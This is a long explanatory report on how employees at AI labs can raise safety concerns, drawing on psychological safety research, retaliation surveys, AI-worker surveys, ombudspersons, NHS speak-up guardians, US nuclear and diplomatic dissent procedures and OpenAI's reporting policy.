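Many of these researchers use a questionnaire by Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School. Employees rate how accurately seven statements describe their team, such as that members can raise difficult problems or that the team tends to hold mistakes against people. According to the *Team Psychological Safety Assessment*, a handout on the scale from a university's Office of Organizational and Professional Development, people who feel safe can focus on shared goals instead of protecting themselves.

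Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements, so that a 2 for "mistakes count against you" becomes a 6, and then take the average. Because psychological safety is a shared belief, they also check that teammates give similar answers before combining those answers into a team score.

A team's average can hide the score that matters most. If the engineer scores 2 and her five teammates each score 6, the mean is 5.3, which looks healthy. Her manager could not tell from it that the one person with a doubt about the test is frightened. The statements also cover only the team, so an engineer could give her teammates top marks and still be afraid of the launch review.

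### Why better-run hospital units reported more errors

Edmondson's interest in psychological safety grew out of an unexpected result. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units and predicted that the well-led ones would have fewer medication errors. Instead, detected error rates were higher in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager.

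Edmondson reasoned that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Willingness may have the greater influence where errors have serious consequences. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse who had made a mistake in the punitive units felt that her manager treated her like a naughty two-year-old, while managers in the open units talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson also asked an assistant who did not know the error rates to observe the units and rank them by openness. His ranking closely matched the detected error rates.

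Edmondson's finding shows why a manager should not treat a low number of reports as good news. It does not prove that the open units were safer for patients, because she studied only eight units and could not count the errors that nobody detected.

In a hypothetical example, one team of AI testers departs from its test plans 20 times a year and reports a quarter of these departures, or five. A second team departs from its plans 12 times a year and reports three quarters of them, or nine. An executive who sees only the reports would conclude that the second team departs from its plans nearly twice as often as the first, when it actually does so less often.

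To interpret the reports, the executive needs an independent count of the problems. Suppose reviewers from outside the team pick 40 test runs at random and find ten departures from the plan, four of which the staff had already reported. The team would be reporting about 40% of its departures. If an audit a year later also finds ten departures in 40 runs, but the staff had reported eight of them, any rise in reports is probably due to staff being more candid rather than to worse testing.

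AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented these fines and lawsuits, because well-run firms might simply have both more reports and fewer violations.

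Harvard Magazine reports that psychological safety in the hospital study differed between units of the same hospital, and that Edmondson considered it a characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of a whole organization. An AI lab's biology testers may therefore feel safe while its product engineers do not, in which case a single company-wide figure would not accurately describe either group.

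### From 51 teams to 136 samples

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) tested the idea more fully at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She began with 17 interviews and eight team meetings, and turned some of what she heard into items for her scale. She then surveyed 427 members of 51 teams and asked two or three managers outside each team to rate its learning and performance. Afterward, she went back to observe and interview some of the teams that had learned most and least.

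Edmondson found that teams with higher psychological safety engaged in more learning behavior, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and that teams that did more of this performed better. She also measured team efficacy, the members' confidence that their team could do its job. Once she took psychological safety into account, this confidence no longer predicted learning behavior. The people in a launch review may likewise be very confident in their team and still not tell each other about their mistakes.

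The seven items had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so people who agreed with one favorable statement tended to agree with the others. This can't show whether people who call their team safe would object to something.

In a 2017 meta-analysis, M. Lance Frazier and colleagues statistically combined later studies, covering 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and learning, better performance and greater satisfaction. It still helped predict performance after Frazier's team controlled for good relations with the leader and how engaged people were in their work.

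Google popularized the idea of psychological safety through Project Aristotle, in which its researchers studied about 180 of the company's teams to learn why some worked better than others. They concluded that psychological safety mattered most, ahead of factors such as dependability and clear roles. Google has published its conclusions and advice for managers but not the underlying data, so outsiders can't check how large the effect was or how well other factors explained the differences between teams. The researchers also did not set out to learn whether a Google engineer could delay a product.

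Three objections apply to much of this research:

- Self-report: employees describe their own candor and, like Asch's students, may misjudge it.
- Shared-method bias: if the same person rates both the team's safety and its performance, a good mood or a fondness for colleagues raises both scores. The two will then appear related even if they are not.
- Reverse causation: success may make a team feel safe. People forgive each other's mistakes more easily after a triumph than after a failure.

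Edmondson used outside managers' ratings in her 1999 study to guard against shared-method bias, but the managers could still have been rating a team's reputation. Combining 136 samples in a meta-analysis reduces the influence of chance, but if most of them are biased in the same direction, the average will be too.

Studies that follow the same organizations for several years can at least show which change came first. Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* because earlier research had mostly focused on teams and left open whether psychological safety helps a whole organization over time. They also measured felt accountability, which is how answerable people feel for their work.

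### Whether a team can feel too safe

Accountability is also part of a dispute about whether more psychological safety is always better. In *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) studied nurses and workers in four other settings. They concluded that people did routine tasks better as psychological safety rose to a certain point, and worse beyond it. According to the abstract, collective accountability can moderate the harm. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Peter Cappelli gives the example of a nurse administering medicine. Patients want her to follow the protocol every time, not to try something new.

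Tom Geraghty, a writer who defends the concept of psychological safety, rejects the conclusion. In *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, he argues that the paper confuses psychological safety with low standards and conflict avoidance. A critical summary of Eldor and colleagues on the same website also objects that nursing is complex work, not routine, and that the downturns are tiny and based on very few people.

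Researchers who suspect a curved relationship between psychological safety and performance often fit an equation such as P = aS − bS², where P is performance and S is psychological safety. If b is positive, the line bends, and performance peaks at S = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 2 and b = 0.15, the peak is at a safety score of 6.67 on the seven-point scale. Performance there is also 6.67, and it falls only to 6.65 at a safety score of 7. So a bend in the line can mean that extra safety stops helping but does no noticeable harm. To show real harm, researchers would need many teams beyond the peak and a clear drop in performance among them.

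Running 400 tasks exactly as planned is fairly routine work, and the engineer's colleagues were relaxed enough to skip 140 of them. Cappelli might see too much comfort and too little accountability, while Geraghty would probably see low standards. Either way, her manager should insist on the plan and make it easy for people to admit when they haven't followed it. This evidence gives AI labs little reason to make their staff more afraid to object.

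### How often people who report suffer for it

Edmondson's scale measures what people expect from their teammates. Other surveys ask employees what happened after they raised a concern. The best-known figures come from the Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit. In its 2017 survey of US employees, 47% had seen misconduct in the previous year. Of those, 69% had reported it, and 44% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

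In a company of 1,000 people with those rates, 470 would see misconduct. About 324 of them would report it, and the other 146 would keep quiet. Of those who reported it, about 143 would say they had faced retaliation.

In the Initiative's 2020 survey, 79% of American reporters said they had suffered retaliation, a sharp rise from three years earlier. It is doubtful that retaliation itself increased that much. The pandemic may have made workplaces harsher, but a change in who answers a survey or how it words the question can also change the result substantially.

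The Initiative counts what employees regarded as retaliation, and nobody investigates each case. This is a reasonable way to study fear, since an engineer who believes her boss punished her will act on that belief. But it is a poor way to count the managers who retaliated, because some employees will blame an ordinary bad rating on having reported a concern, and others will never discover that reporting one is why they stopped being invited to meetings.

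The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees from unfair treatment, got a lower figure in 2010. Among people who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified as the source, about a third said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal. The Board's figure and the Initiative's measure different things, because the Board counted threats and included only people who believed they had been identified.

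Neither figure gives the risk that employees who stayed silent would have faced by reporting, because employees with decent managers are probably more willing to report. Suppose half of a company's managers retaliate against 60% of the employees who report concerns, and the other half against 10%. If 20 employees with harsh managers report concerns and 80 with decent managers do, 12 in the first group and 8 in the second suffer retaliation, and a survey would find a rate of 20%. An employee who stayed silent because her manager is harsh would have faced a 60% risk if she had reported.

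People's fear of speaking up also depends on what they would be reporting. Culture Shift's *UK Employees Are Scared to Speak Up About Bad Behaviour* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 British employees on bullying and harassment. In the previous 12 months, 28% had experienced bullying or harassment, and almost 60% of them chose not to report it. Among all respondents, 37% said that speaking up wasn't worth the personal risk. But a victim of harassment has to accuse a particular person, often without witnesses, whereas the engineer could ask for the remaining tasks without accusing anyone.

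These surveys would hardly capture the engineer's case. If asked whether she had seen misconduct, she might truthfully say no, because stopping a test early could be an honest mistake. General surveys give a rough idea of how often people feel punished for reporting wrongdoing, but not of how often they feel punished for disputing a technical judgment.

### What AI workers have told researchers

There appears to be no representative survey of staff at frontier AI developers. The available evidence comes from volunteers, interviews and surveys of a broader group of AI workers.

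*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. As reasons for their silence, 42% named the fear of an industry blacklist and 40% the fear of losing equity or vesting, the process by which employees earn their shares over time. These fears differ from those in Edmondson's scale, which concern teammates. A supportive team can't protect an engineer from a blacklist or replace the shares she loses when she leaves.

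The 82% includes anyone who stayed silent even once in their career about a worry over safety, capability or accuracy, so somebody who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. "AI worker" is also a much wider term than "employee of a frontier developer". The figure makes it plausible that silence about dangerous AI is common in the industry, but it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI or Anthropic staff who are hiding a safety concern.

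The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research on AI engineers in general. The research concluded that engineers recognize ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has come closest to the right population. Its founder, Karl Koch, described interim results in a 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI had made a separate survey link for each company and passed the links on through its network, then added a public call for responses. It collected no names. Koch gave these results:

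- About half of the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- The vast majority had received no training on how to raise concerns.
- More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
- All of them doubted that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

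Many of these answers concern ignorance and futility, not fear. In the decision rule, p is the chance of changing the outcome, and it is very low for a person who doesn't know where to send a concern, however kind her manager is. Doubt about one's own judgment also fits the engineer's case. One respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. A promise of protection would not help such a person much, but a conversation with an independent expert might.

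Some respondents feared retaliation. One quoted by AIWI expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees and contractors, some of whom suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, employees could lose their anonymity by taking the training, before they had reported anything.

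In *Call on AI Companies*, a post about its transparency campaign, AIWI said that conversations had also left it with an "okay" impression of the system at one or more of the companies, which it did not name.

Koch presented the survey results as percentages without giving the number of respondents, so "all of them" could mean ten people or 200. Nobody can calculate a response rate either, because the number of people who saw the public call is unknown. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection, and its network probably contains more people with concerns than a random group of engineers would.

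Self-selection could distort such a survey in either direction. Koch estimates that a few thousand insiders worldwide might see the most serious problems. Suppose there are 3,000, and 600 of them, or 20%, have withheld a safety concern. If 20% of those 600 answer the survey but only 5% of the other 2,400 do, each group supplies 120 responses, and AIWI would find that half of the staff have withheld a concern. If instead fear keeps the response rate among those 600 to 2%, while 10% of the others answer, the groups supply 12 and 240 responses, and AIWI would find that about 5% have withheld a concern.

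A newer AIWI survey, developed with Coventry University, is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI has promised a report but says it won't rank the companies.

Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, which protects respondents but makes it harder to confirm that they work at a lab. AIWI therefore includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory responses and suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. On its page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. Employees worried about being identified might notice this inconsistency.

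Interviews can explain in more detail why employees stay silent, but they can't show how common silence is. An early example is a March 2024 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone's founders spoke to more than 200 people over about a year, including officials, outside experts and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the lab employees privately worried that commercial incentives were driving their executives' safety decisions. Gladstone did not choose the employees at random, and it used their accounts to argue for strict regulation. The interviews took place before several developers had published the frameworks and reporting procedures they use now.

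The two dozen sources Mills drew on in November 2026 are much more recent, but people who talk to a reporter have already decided to speak to someone. The same is true of the six named and 16 anonymous insiders in an AIWI collection of cases, which records what they reported and the harm they suffered for it. Nobody can calculate the risk of retaliation from such a collection, because an engineer whose manager thanked her and reran the test would have no reason to be in it.

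A developer could learn much more about its own staff by having an outside university survey every employee and publish the response rate. Questions about the past year would be more useful than general questions about whether people feel safe. For example, the survey could ask whether employees had doubted a safety test, whom they told, and what happened next. The university would have to keep individual answers from the company and combine the results for small teams, so that a manager of six testers could not work out which of them had been afraid.

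## Ombudspersons, speak-up guardians and formal dissent procedures in other fields

Some of the AI workers who answered AIWI's survey doubted that they could tell whether a concern was serious. People with such doubts may want advice before they file a report under their own names. Many universities, companies and public agencies employ an organizational ombudsperson, who gives confidential advice but doesn't rule on cases. England's National Health Service (NHS) has speak-up guardians, who also press managers for an answer. Two American government bodies instead let experts object in writing and promise them a reasoned reply.

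### What an ombudsperson does

The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) names four principles for the profession:

- Independence: the ombudsperson works outside the ordinary management structure. Under the International Ombudsman Association's *Standards of Practice*, an older text from before the association changed its name, she holds no other post that might compromise her independence. She alone decides whether and how to act on a concern.
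- Impartiality: she takes neither the employee's side nor the company's.
- Informality: she doesn't conduct formal investigations or make binding decisions.
- Confidentiality: she tells nobody what she has heard unless the visitor agrees. The International Ombudsman Association's *Code of Ethics* makes one exception, for an imminent risk of serious harm.

The same code calls for independence "to the highest degree possible within the organization", a qualification that matters because the organization pays her salary. Her independence also depends on whom she reports to. The International Ombuds Association's existing standards have the ombuds program report to the highest authority possible, but in January 2026 the association proposed requiring only a level of senior leadership high enough to ensure independence.

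Suppose the engineer with the shortened biology test goes to see an ombudsperson nine days before the launch. The visit might go like this:

1. The ombudsperson explains the four principles and the exception for imminent harm before the engineer gives any details.
2. The engineer describes what happened. The ombudsperson's questions help her separate what she knows (the team stopped at 260 tasks) from what she suspects (the full test would have given a different result).
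3. They go through the options. The engineer could rehearse a conversation with her team lead, ask the ombudsperson to bring the two of them together, let the ombudsperson raise the general problem with a senior manager, or file a formal report.
4. The engineer chooses. The ombudsperson contacts nobody without her permission, and can decline to take a step that the engineer wants.
5. Afterward, the ombudsperson gets rid of her notes. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, for example, the university's ombuds office keeps no permanent records about visitors. She can still tell senior leaders about a pattern, such as visitors from several teams describing shortened tests.

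Raising "the general problem" may not conceal the engineer's identity, because so few people know about the missing tasks. An ombudsperson would normally wait until she could mention several teams at once, but the engineer can't wait that long.

The exception for imminent harm is also hard to apply to AI. At UC Santa Cruz, the ombudsperson decides whether a threat is imminent, and she probably has in mind a visitor who talks of suicide or violence. A model that might help somebody make a weapon months after its release could be judged an imminent threat or not, so the engineer would be wise to ask about this at step 1.

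### Why telling an ombudsperson is not telling the company

A company is legally "on notice" of a problem once someone authorized to receive complaints on its behalf learns about it. The company may then have a duty to act, and it can't later plead ignorance. An ombudsperson's charter normally denies her that authority. The University of California, for example, doesn't allow its ombuds offices to receive notice for the university. The rule protects confidentiality. If every conversation with the ombudsperson put the company on notice, she would have to pass on what she heard so that managers could respond.

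If the engineer talks only to the ombudsperson and the launch goes ahead, the company can truthfully say that nobody reported the missing tasks to it. If she gets a bad rating three months later, she will struggle to show that it was retaliation, because her manager can't have punished her for a report he never knew about. A careful ombudsperson explains these risks to visitors at the first meeting and tells them how to put the company on notice if they want to.

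Courts may not protect the confidentiality of conversations with an ombudsperson either. In 1997 a US federal appeals court refused to recognize a legal privilege for communications with the ombudsman at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The profession has sought firmer protection. On February 9, 2026, the American Bar Association's House of Delegates voted unanimously to urge states to enact a model law on organizational ombuds practice, according to the International Ombuds Association. The model law has no force in a state until the legislature adopts it.

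### The origin of England's speak-up guardians

Sir Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the care scandal at Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or community services). The government then asked him to review how staff could feel safe raising concerns about patients. He published his review in February 2015. More than 19,500 NHS staff answered a survey for it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Whistleblowing guardians should be appointed within NHS organisations, Francis says*.

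The Department of Health's *Consultation on the implementation of the recommendations, principles and actions* (2015) reprints Francis's 20 principles. Francis wanted each chief executive to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian "to act in a genuinely independent capacity". Being appointed by the chief executive is in tension with that independence, since the guardian may receive a concern about the chief executive. Francis also proposed other roles that could compensate for this. A board member from outside the management would also take concerns directly from staff, and an independent national officer would review cases that an organization had handled badly. The officer could advise an organization or its regulator to act, but could not overrule either. The department asked the public whether guardians should report to this officer or to their own chief executives.

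NHS trusts began appointing guardians in October 2016, and the national officer became the National Guardian, whose small office trains and supports the guardians. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,519 guardians in 820 organizations, including hospices and private providers. Guardians listen to people who raise concerns and try to make sure they get a timely response and learn the outcome. They also look for what keeps other staff quiet. A guardian's role is to help people speak up, whereas an ombudsperson would stay neutral about whether they should.

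### Nine years of case numbers

Guardians report their cases to the National Guardian's Office every quarter, and its *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers every financial year since 2017/18. "Detriment" is the NHS term for bad treatment that a person believes they suffered for speaking up.

| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Patient safety or quality | Perceived detriment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
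| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 28.8% | 4.6% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 18.0% | 3.1% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 2.9% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% |

Cases brought to NHS speak-up guardians rose more than fivefold. The number of guardians grew from about 200 to more than 1,500 over the same period, so some of the increase reflects staff having more people to take a concern to. As with Edmondson's hospital units, nobody can tell from the count alone whether the NHS has more problems or its staff are more willing to report them.

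People mostly bring guardians complaints about each other. In 2025/26, 41.3% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior. The share about patient safety has nearly halved since the first year, although the number of such cases almost tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. A lab that appointed a guardian to hear concerns about dangerous models should expect many complaints about rude managers. Hearing these complaints may still be useful, because a tester who is afraid of her manager is less likely to tell him about a skipped test.

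About seven in eight people who went to a guardian said who they were, so the guardian could ask follow-up questions and report back. A concern raised this way can therefore keep some of the persuasive force it would lose as an anonymous message on an integrity line. But people who would never give their name to anyone may not go to a guardian at all.

Among the 10,387 people who gave feedback in 2025/26, 75.9% said they would speak up again, down from 85.3% in 2019/20. Hardly any of the others said no. Most of the fall came from a rise in the share who said they didn't know, which more than doubled to 14.3%. The feedback covers only about a quarter of cases, and people whose guardian did nothing for them may not reply.

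### How much detriment the figures miss

The figures in the detriment column can't be compared directly with the American surveys in which 44% or more of people who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. The column's figures are far lower, but a guardian records a case when it comes in or soon afterward, and a missed promotion may follow a year later.

In *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental health trusts*, Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) asked 87 guardians whether workers suffered detriment for speaking up, and 59 (68%) said yes. Jones and colleagues call this a notable discrepancy with the official figure, which was then about 5% of cases.

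But the 68% is a share of guardians and the 5% is a share of cases, so they can both be right. If each case independently has a 5% chance of involving detriment, a guardian who has handled 22 cases has a 1 − 0.95²² chance, or about 68%, of having met at least one. So the interviews don't prove that the official figure is too low. The better evidence for undercounting is that guardians often told the researchers they never heard back from the people they had helped.

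The interviews do describe cases of detriment. One ward manager told her superiors that too few senior doctors were covering the ward, and they moved her to another job. The guardian and a trade union got her an apology and an offer of her old post, but by then some of her staff had left in protest and the ward had changed. In another case, a worker left her email open, and a colleague printed her messages to the guardian and gave them to the person she had complained about.

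Guardians sometimes found no retaliation. One worker who had spoken up thought her manager had cancelled her holiday to punish her, but the guardian found that she had asked for it at the last minute, when the ward needed cover. An engineer at an AI lab who gets a bad rating after a launch review might also benefit from having someone make this kind of inquiry, whatever the result.

### Time, resources and closeness to management

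The evaluation by Jones and colleagues is the main independent study of the guardians. The researchers reviewed 34 papers on helping health workers speak up and interviewed the 87 guardians by telephone. They also spent three months in each of six trusts, where they interviewed more than 100 people and watched about 240 hours of meetings and other work.

Interviews with 87 speak-up guardians found that the title covered many different jobs. Forty-four had a day a week or less for the role, including some who had no time for it at all, and only 11 did it full time. Senior managers had told one guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the guardian received far more. Another resigned because clinical work had to come first. Even so, 52 of the 87 thought they could fully or mostly do what the role required, often by working unpaid hours or letting their other job suffer.

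NHS trusts had 417 guardians in March 2026 and recorded 33,609 cases in 2025/26, or about 81 per guardian. With that caseload, a guardian who has one day a week for the role, perhaps 45 days a year, could spend little more than half a day on each case.

One of the six trusts kept its guardian at six hours a week because its leaders reasoned that a good system would produce few concerns. When few came in, they took this as confirmation, despite having evidence that the system wasn't working well. Two other trusts monitored the role more openly, saw that demand was growing, and added staff and counselling. Their guardians then had time to go looking for problems.

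Trusts also varied in how they appointed guardians. More than a third of the guardians (33 of 87) got the job through a closed process, often after a senior manager approached them personally. One director of nursing learned that she was the guardian on her second day at work. Whenever a trust asked its staff what they wanted, they chose a full-time, openly recruited guardian, and each time an outsider got the job.

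Closeness to management can help a guardian as well as harm one. A guardian who has worked with the executives knows whom to call and hears things informally. According to NIHR's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds*, a summary from the research's public funder, one senior guardian said that junior guardians had trouble getting managers to respond, while some staff found a senior one too intimidating to approach. In the case studies, the most independent guardian had little experience of corporate life and stayed out of management projects. Two others periodically challenged established boundaries and described symptoms close to burnout.

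Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to talk may have favored the role or given answers that sounded good. The study also can't show whether patients became safer. Guardians' jobs differed so much that the researchers thought it pointless to rank guardians from different trusts.

### Safer to speak, but no more useful

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) reports results from the annual NHS Staff Survey. In 2015, before the guardians started, 68% of staff felt secure raising concerns about clinical practice. That share rose to 75% in 2021 and fell to 71.5% in 2023. The share confident that their organization would address such concerns was 56% in 2015 and 56.8% in 2023.

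The National Guardian's Office reports that in the 2025 results, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe practice and 55.5% trusted their organization to act. After nearly a decade of guardians, staff feel slightly safer speaking up, but their confidence that their organization will act has not changed. The pandemic and severe pressure on the NHS also affected this period, and nobody knows what the figures would have been without guardians. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a role that can support the person who speaks up but can't make a manager change anything.

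One guardian described workers who arrived stressed and ready to resign because they had already spoken up and nobody had responded. Workers often told another guardian that they would have left without a guardian to turn to. In Hirschman's terms, the guardian was keeping critics in the organization who would otherwise have chosen exit.

### The closure of the National Guardian's Office

The 2025 patient safety review, led by Dr Penny Dash, recommended abolishing the national office. The office had 16 full-time-equivalent staff, about £1.5 million a year in funding and no basis in statute. The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) quotes the reasoning that guardians were now in place across the NHS, so their employers could take over the office's responsibilities, with the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, checking on them.

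The National Guardian's Office closed on June 30, 2026, but local guardians remain. The office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard Contract* (2025) confirmed that NHS contracts would still require them in 2026/27. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) sets out what happens to the office's other work. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, now provides basic training, advises guardians and collects data. It ended the office's reviews of how organizations handle concerns, closed the public register of guardians and paused national data collection from family doctors and private providers. In July, it published its own guide to collecting the data, *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* (2026).

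Patient Safety Learning objects that NHS England would be judging its own performance if it analyzed how safe NHS staff feel. The charity adds that inspections are infrequent, so the regulator may miss a trust that treats its guardian badly. Guardians took such problems to the national office. Of the 184 support calls the office took in its last year, 37.2% came from guardians who wanted help with their role, often because leaders gave them too little backing or time.

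A speak-up guardian at an AI lab would initially have no outside office to support her. If the chief executive cut her hours after she handled an awkward case, she would need someone outside the company to call.

### Written dissent at a nuclear regulator and in diplomacy

The engineer's case may be an honest disagreement, in which neither advice nor protection settles whether 260 tasks were enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has long had a procedure for technical disputes of this kind. Any employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position on a safety matter can file a "differing professional opinion". The steps are roughly these:

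1. The employee writes down the agency's position, her own view and what could happen if the agency is wrong.
2. A manager forms a panel of three people who were not involved in the original decision. The employee proposes candidates for one of the seats.
3. The panel interviews her, examines the evidence and writes a report.
4. The head of her office or region decides and gives her written reasons. The agency's target has been about four months from acceptance, and hard cases have taken longer.
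5. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's top career official, or to the chairman if her office reports to the commissioners.

The NRC also has a faster route, called non-concurrence, for documents that are still in draft. An employee who helped prepare or review a document can decline to endorse it and write down why. The person who signs the document then receives the draft with her objection and management's response.

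The best-known differing opinion came from Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2013 he argued that the plant should not keep running until its owner showed that key equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied nearby faults. The panel and the responsible director disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. He did get the detailed, expert answer that the procedure promises. This one case doesn't show that the NRC listens too little, since Peck may have been wrong.

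NRC staff don't always trust the agency's formal dissent procedure. In 2016, seven NRC engineers instead used a petition process meant for the public to demand that the agency make plants fix an electrical design flaw. The NRC forbids retaliation, but some employees who filed formal objections later told the agency they believed their appraisals or careers had suffered. Such beliefs are hard to check, for the same reason that the engineer could never be sure about her poor rating.

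The State Department's Dissent Channel dates from 1971, when many American diplomats disagreed with the Vietnam War. US citizens employed by the department can use it to challenge foreign policy, though not to complain about their own treatment at work. The department's rules have long made the Policy Planning Staff, a small group that advises the Secretary of State, responsible for answering messages. The staff should acknowledge each one within two working days and normally reply in substance within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals.

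American diplomats have had little visible success with the State Department's Dissent Channel. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent a dissent telegram signed by 20 officials against Washington's silence over mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy and had Blood recalled. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes on the Syrian government, and the policy didn't change. The following year, about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. His press secretary said in public that they should get with the program or go, which suggests that a written ban on reprisals may offer little protection.

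Replies to formal dissent can also come too late. Twenty-three diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul warned on July 13, 2021 that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Kabul fell 33 days later. At its normal pace, the State Department might not have replied until after the city fell.

Famous cases are a poor sample because a message that quietly changed a policy would rarely reach the newspapers. The department keeps most dissent messages secret, so outsiders can't work out how often they succeed.

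### Choosing between the designs

The three designs differ most in how they trade secrecy against the power to get an answer:

| | Ombudsperson | Speak-up guardian | Formal dissent procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside the management line, but on the payroll | Varies; many also hold another job in the organization | A separate panel at the NRC; the Secretary's own advisers at the State Department |
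| Power to compel an answer | None | Can press managers and go to the board | Rules call for a written reply |
| Protection | Secrecy | Confidentiality, plus help if others retaliate | A ban on retaliation, but senior people learn who objected |
| Records | None on individuals | Case notes and published totals | A full file of the argument and the reply |

In the decision rule, an ombudsperson mainly lowers r, the chance of retaliation. A formal procedure should raise p, the chance of changing the decision, because someone with authority has to engage with the argument, but it may also raise r. A speak-up guardian slightly raises p and slightly lowers r.

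If a released model later turns out to be dangerous, investigators could also read a dissent file to learn who knew about the missing tasks. The ombudsperson would have no record to show them. Written dissent may therefore reassure an engineer who wants proof that she spoke up, but it also gives company lawyers reason to be nervous.

None of the deadlines suits an engineer who has nine days. Non-concurrence comes closest because it doesn't require a long review to finish before the decision. At a lab, she would write half a page about the 140 missing tasks, her team lead would add his reply, and both would go to the launch reviewers with the test summary. The reviewers could still approve the launch, but they would know about the missing tasks when they did.

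### Bringing such roles into AI labs

A title alone does not make someone an ombudsperson. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both receives noncompliance reports and approves launches, the kind of double role that the ombuds standards forbid.

Several published proposals resemble these roles. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and can serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Such a team could find out whether the other 140 tasks mattered. But auditors have to investigate and report, so they couldn't offer an ombudsperson's confidentiality. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for an anonymous way to raise risk concerns with the board,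 regulators and a suitable independent organization.

AIWI has built part of this outside the companies. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. Those experts could help the engineer judge whether one attempt per task is generally enough, but they couldn't tell her whether another team at her own lab ran the full test last month.

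A lab that wanted to keep concerns confidential and also get answers to them would need at least two people. An ombudsperson who also had to demand written replies from the team involved would often have to reveal that someone had complained, and employees would stop trusting her. A second officer could handle written objections and have the right to take them to the launch reviewers. Neither should hold shares in the company, because a delayed launch could then cost them money.

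## How an anonymous reporting channel works: OpenAI's policy and hotline data

At OpenAI, a single Compliance team is responsible for both keeping a concern confidential and getting it answered. The team runs the Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, which takes anonymous reports around the clock. The team also tracks each report, coordinates the review and tells the reporter the outcome. The current rules are in the *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), published on January 12, 2026, and apply to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

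### Two kinds of report

OpenAI handles alleged misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. A misconduct report goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to confirm within two business days that it has received the report.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, usually to Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.
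3. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
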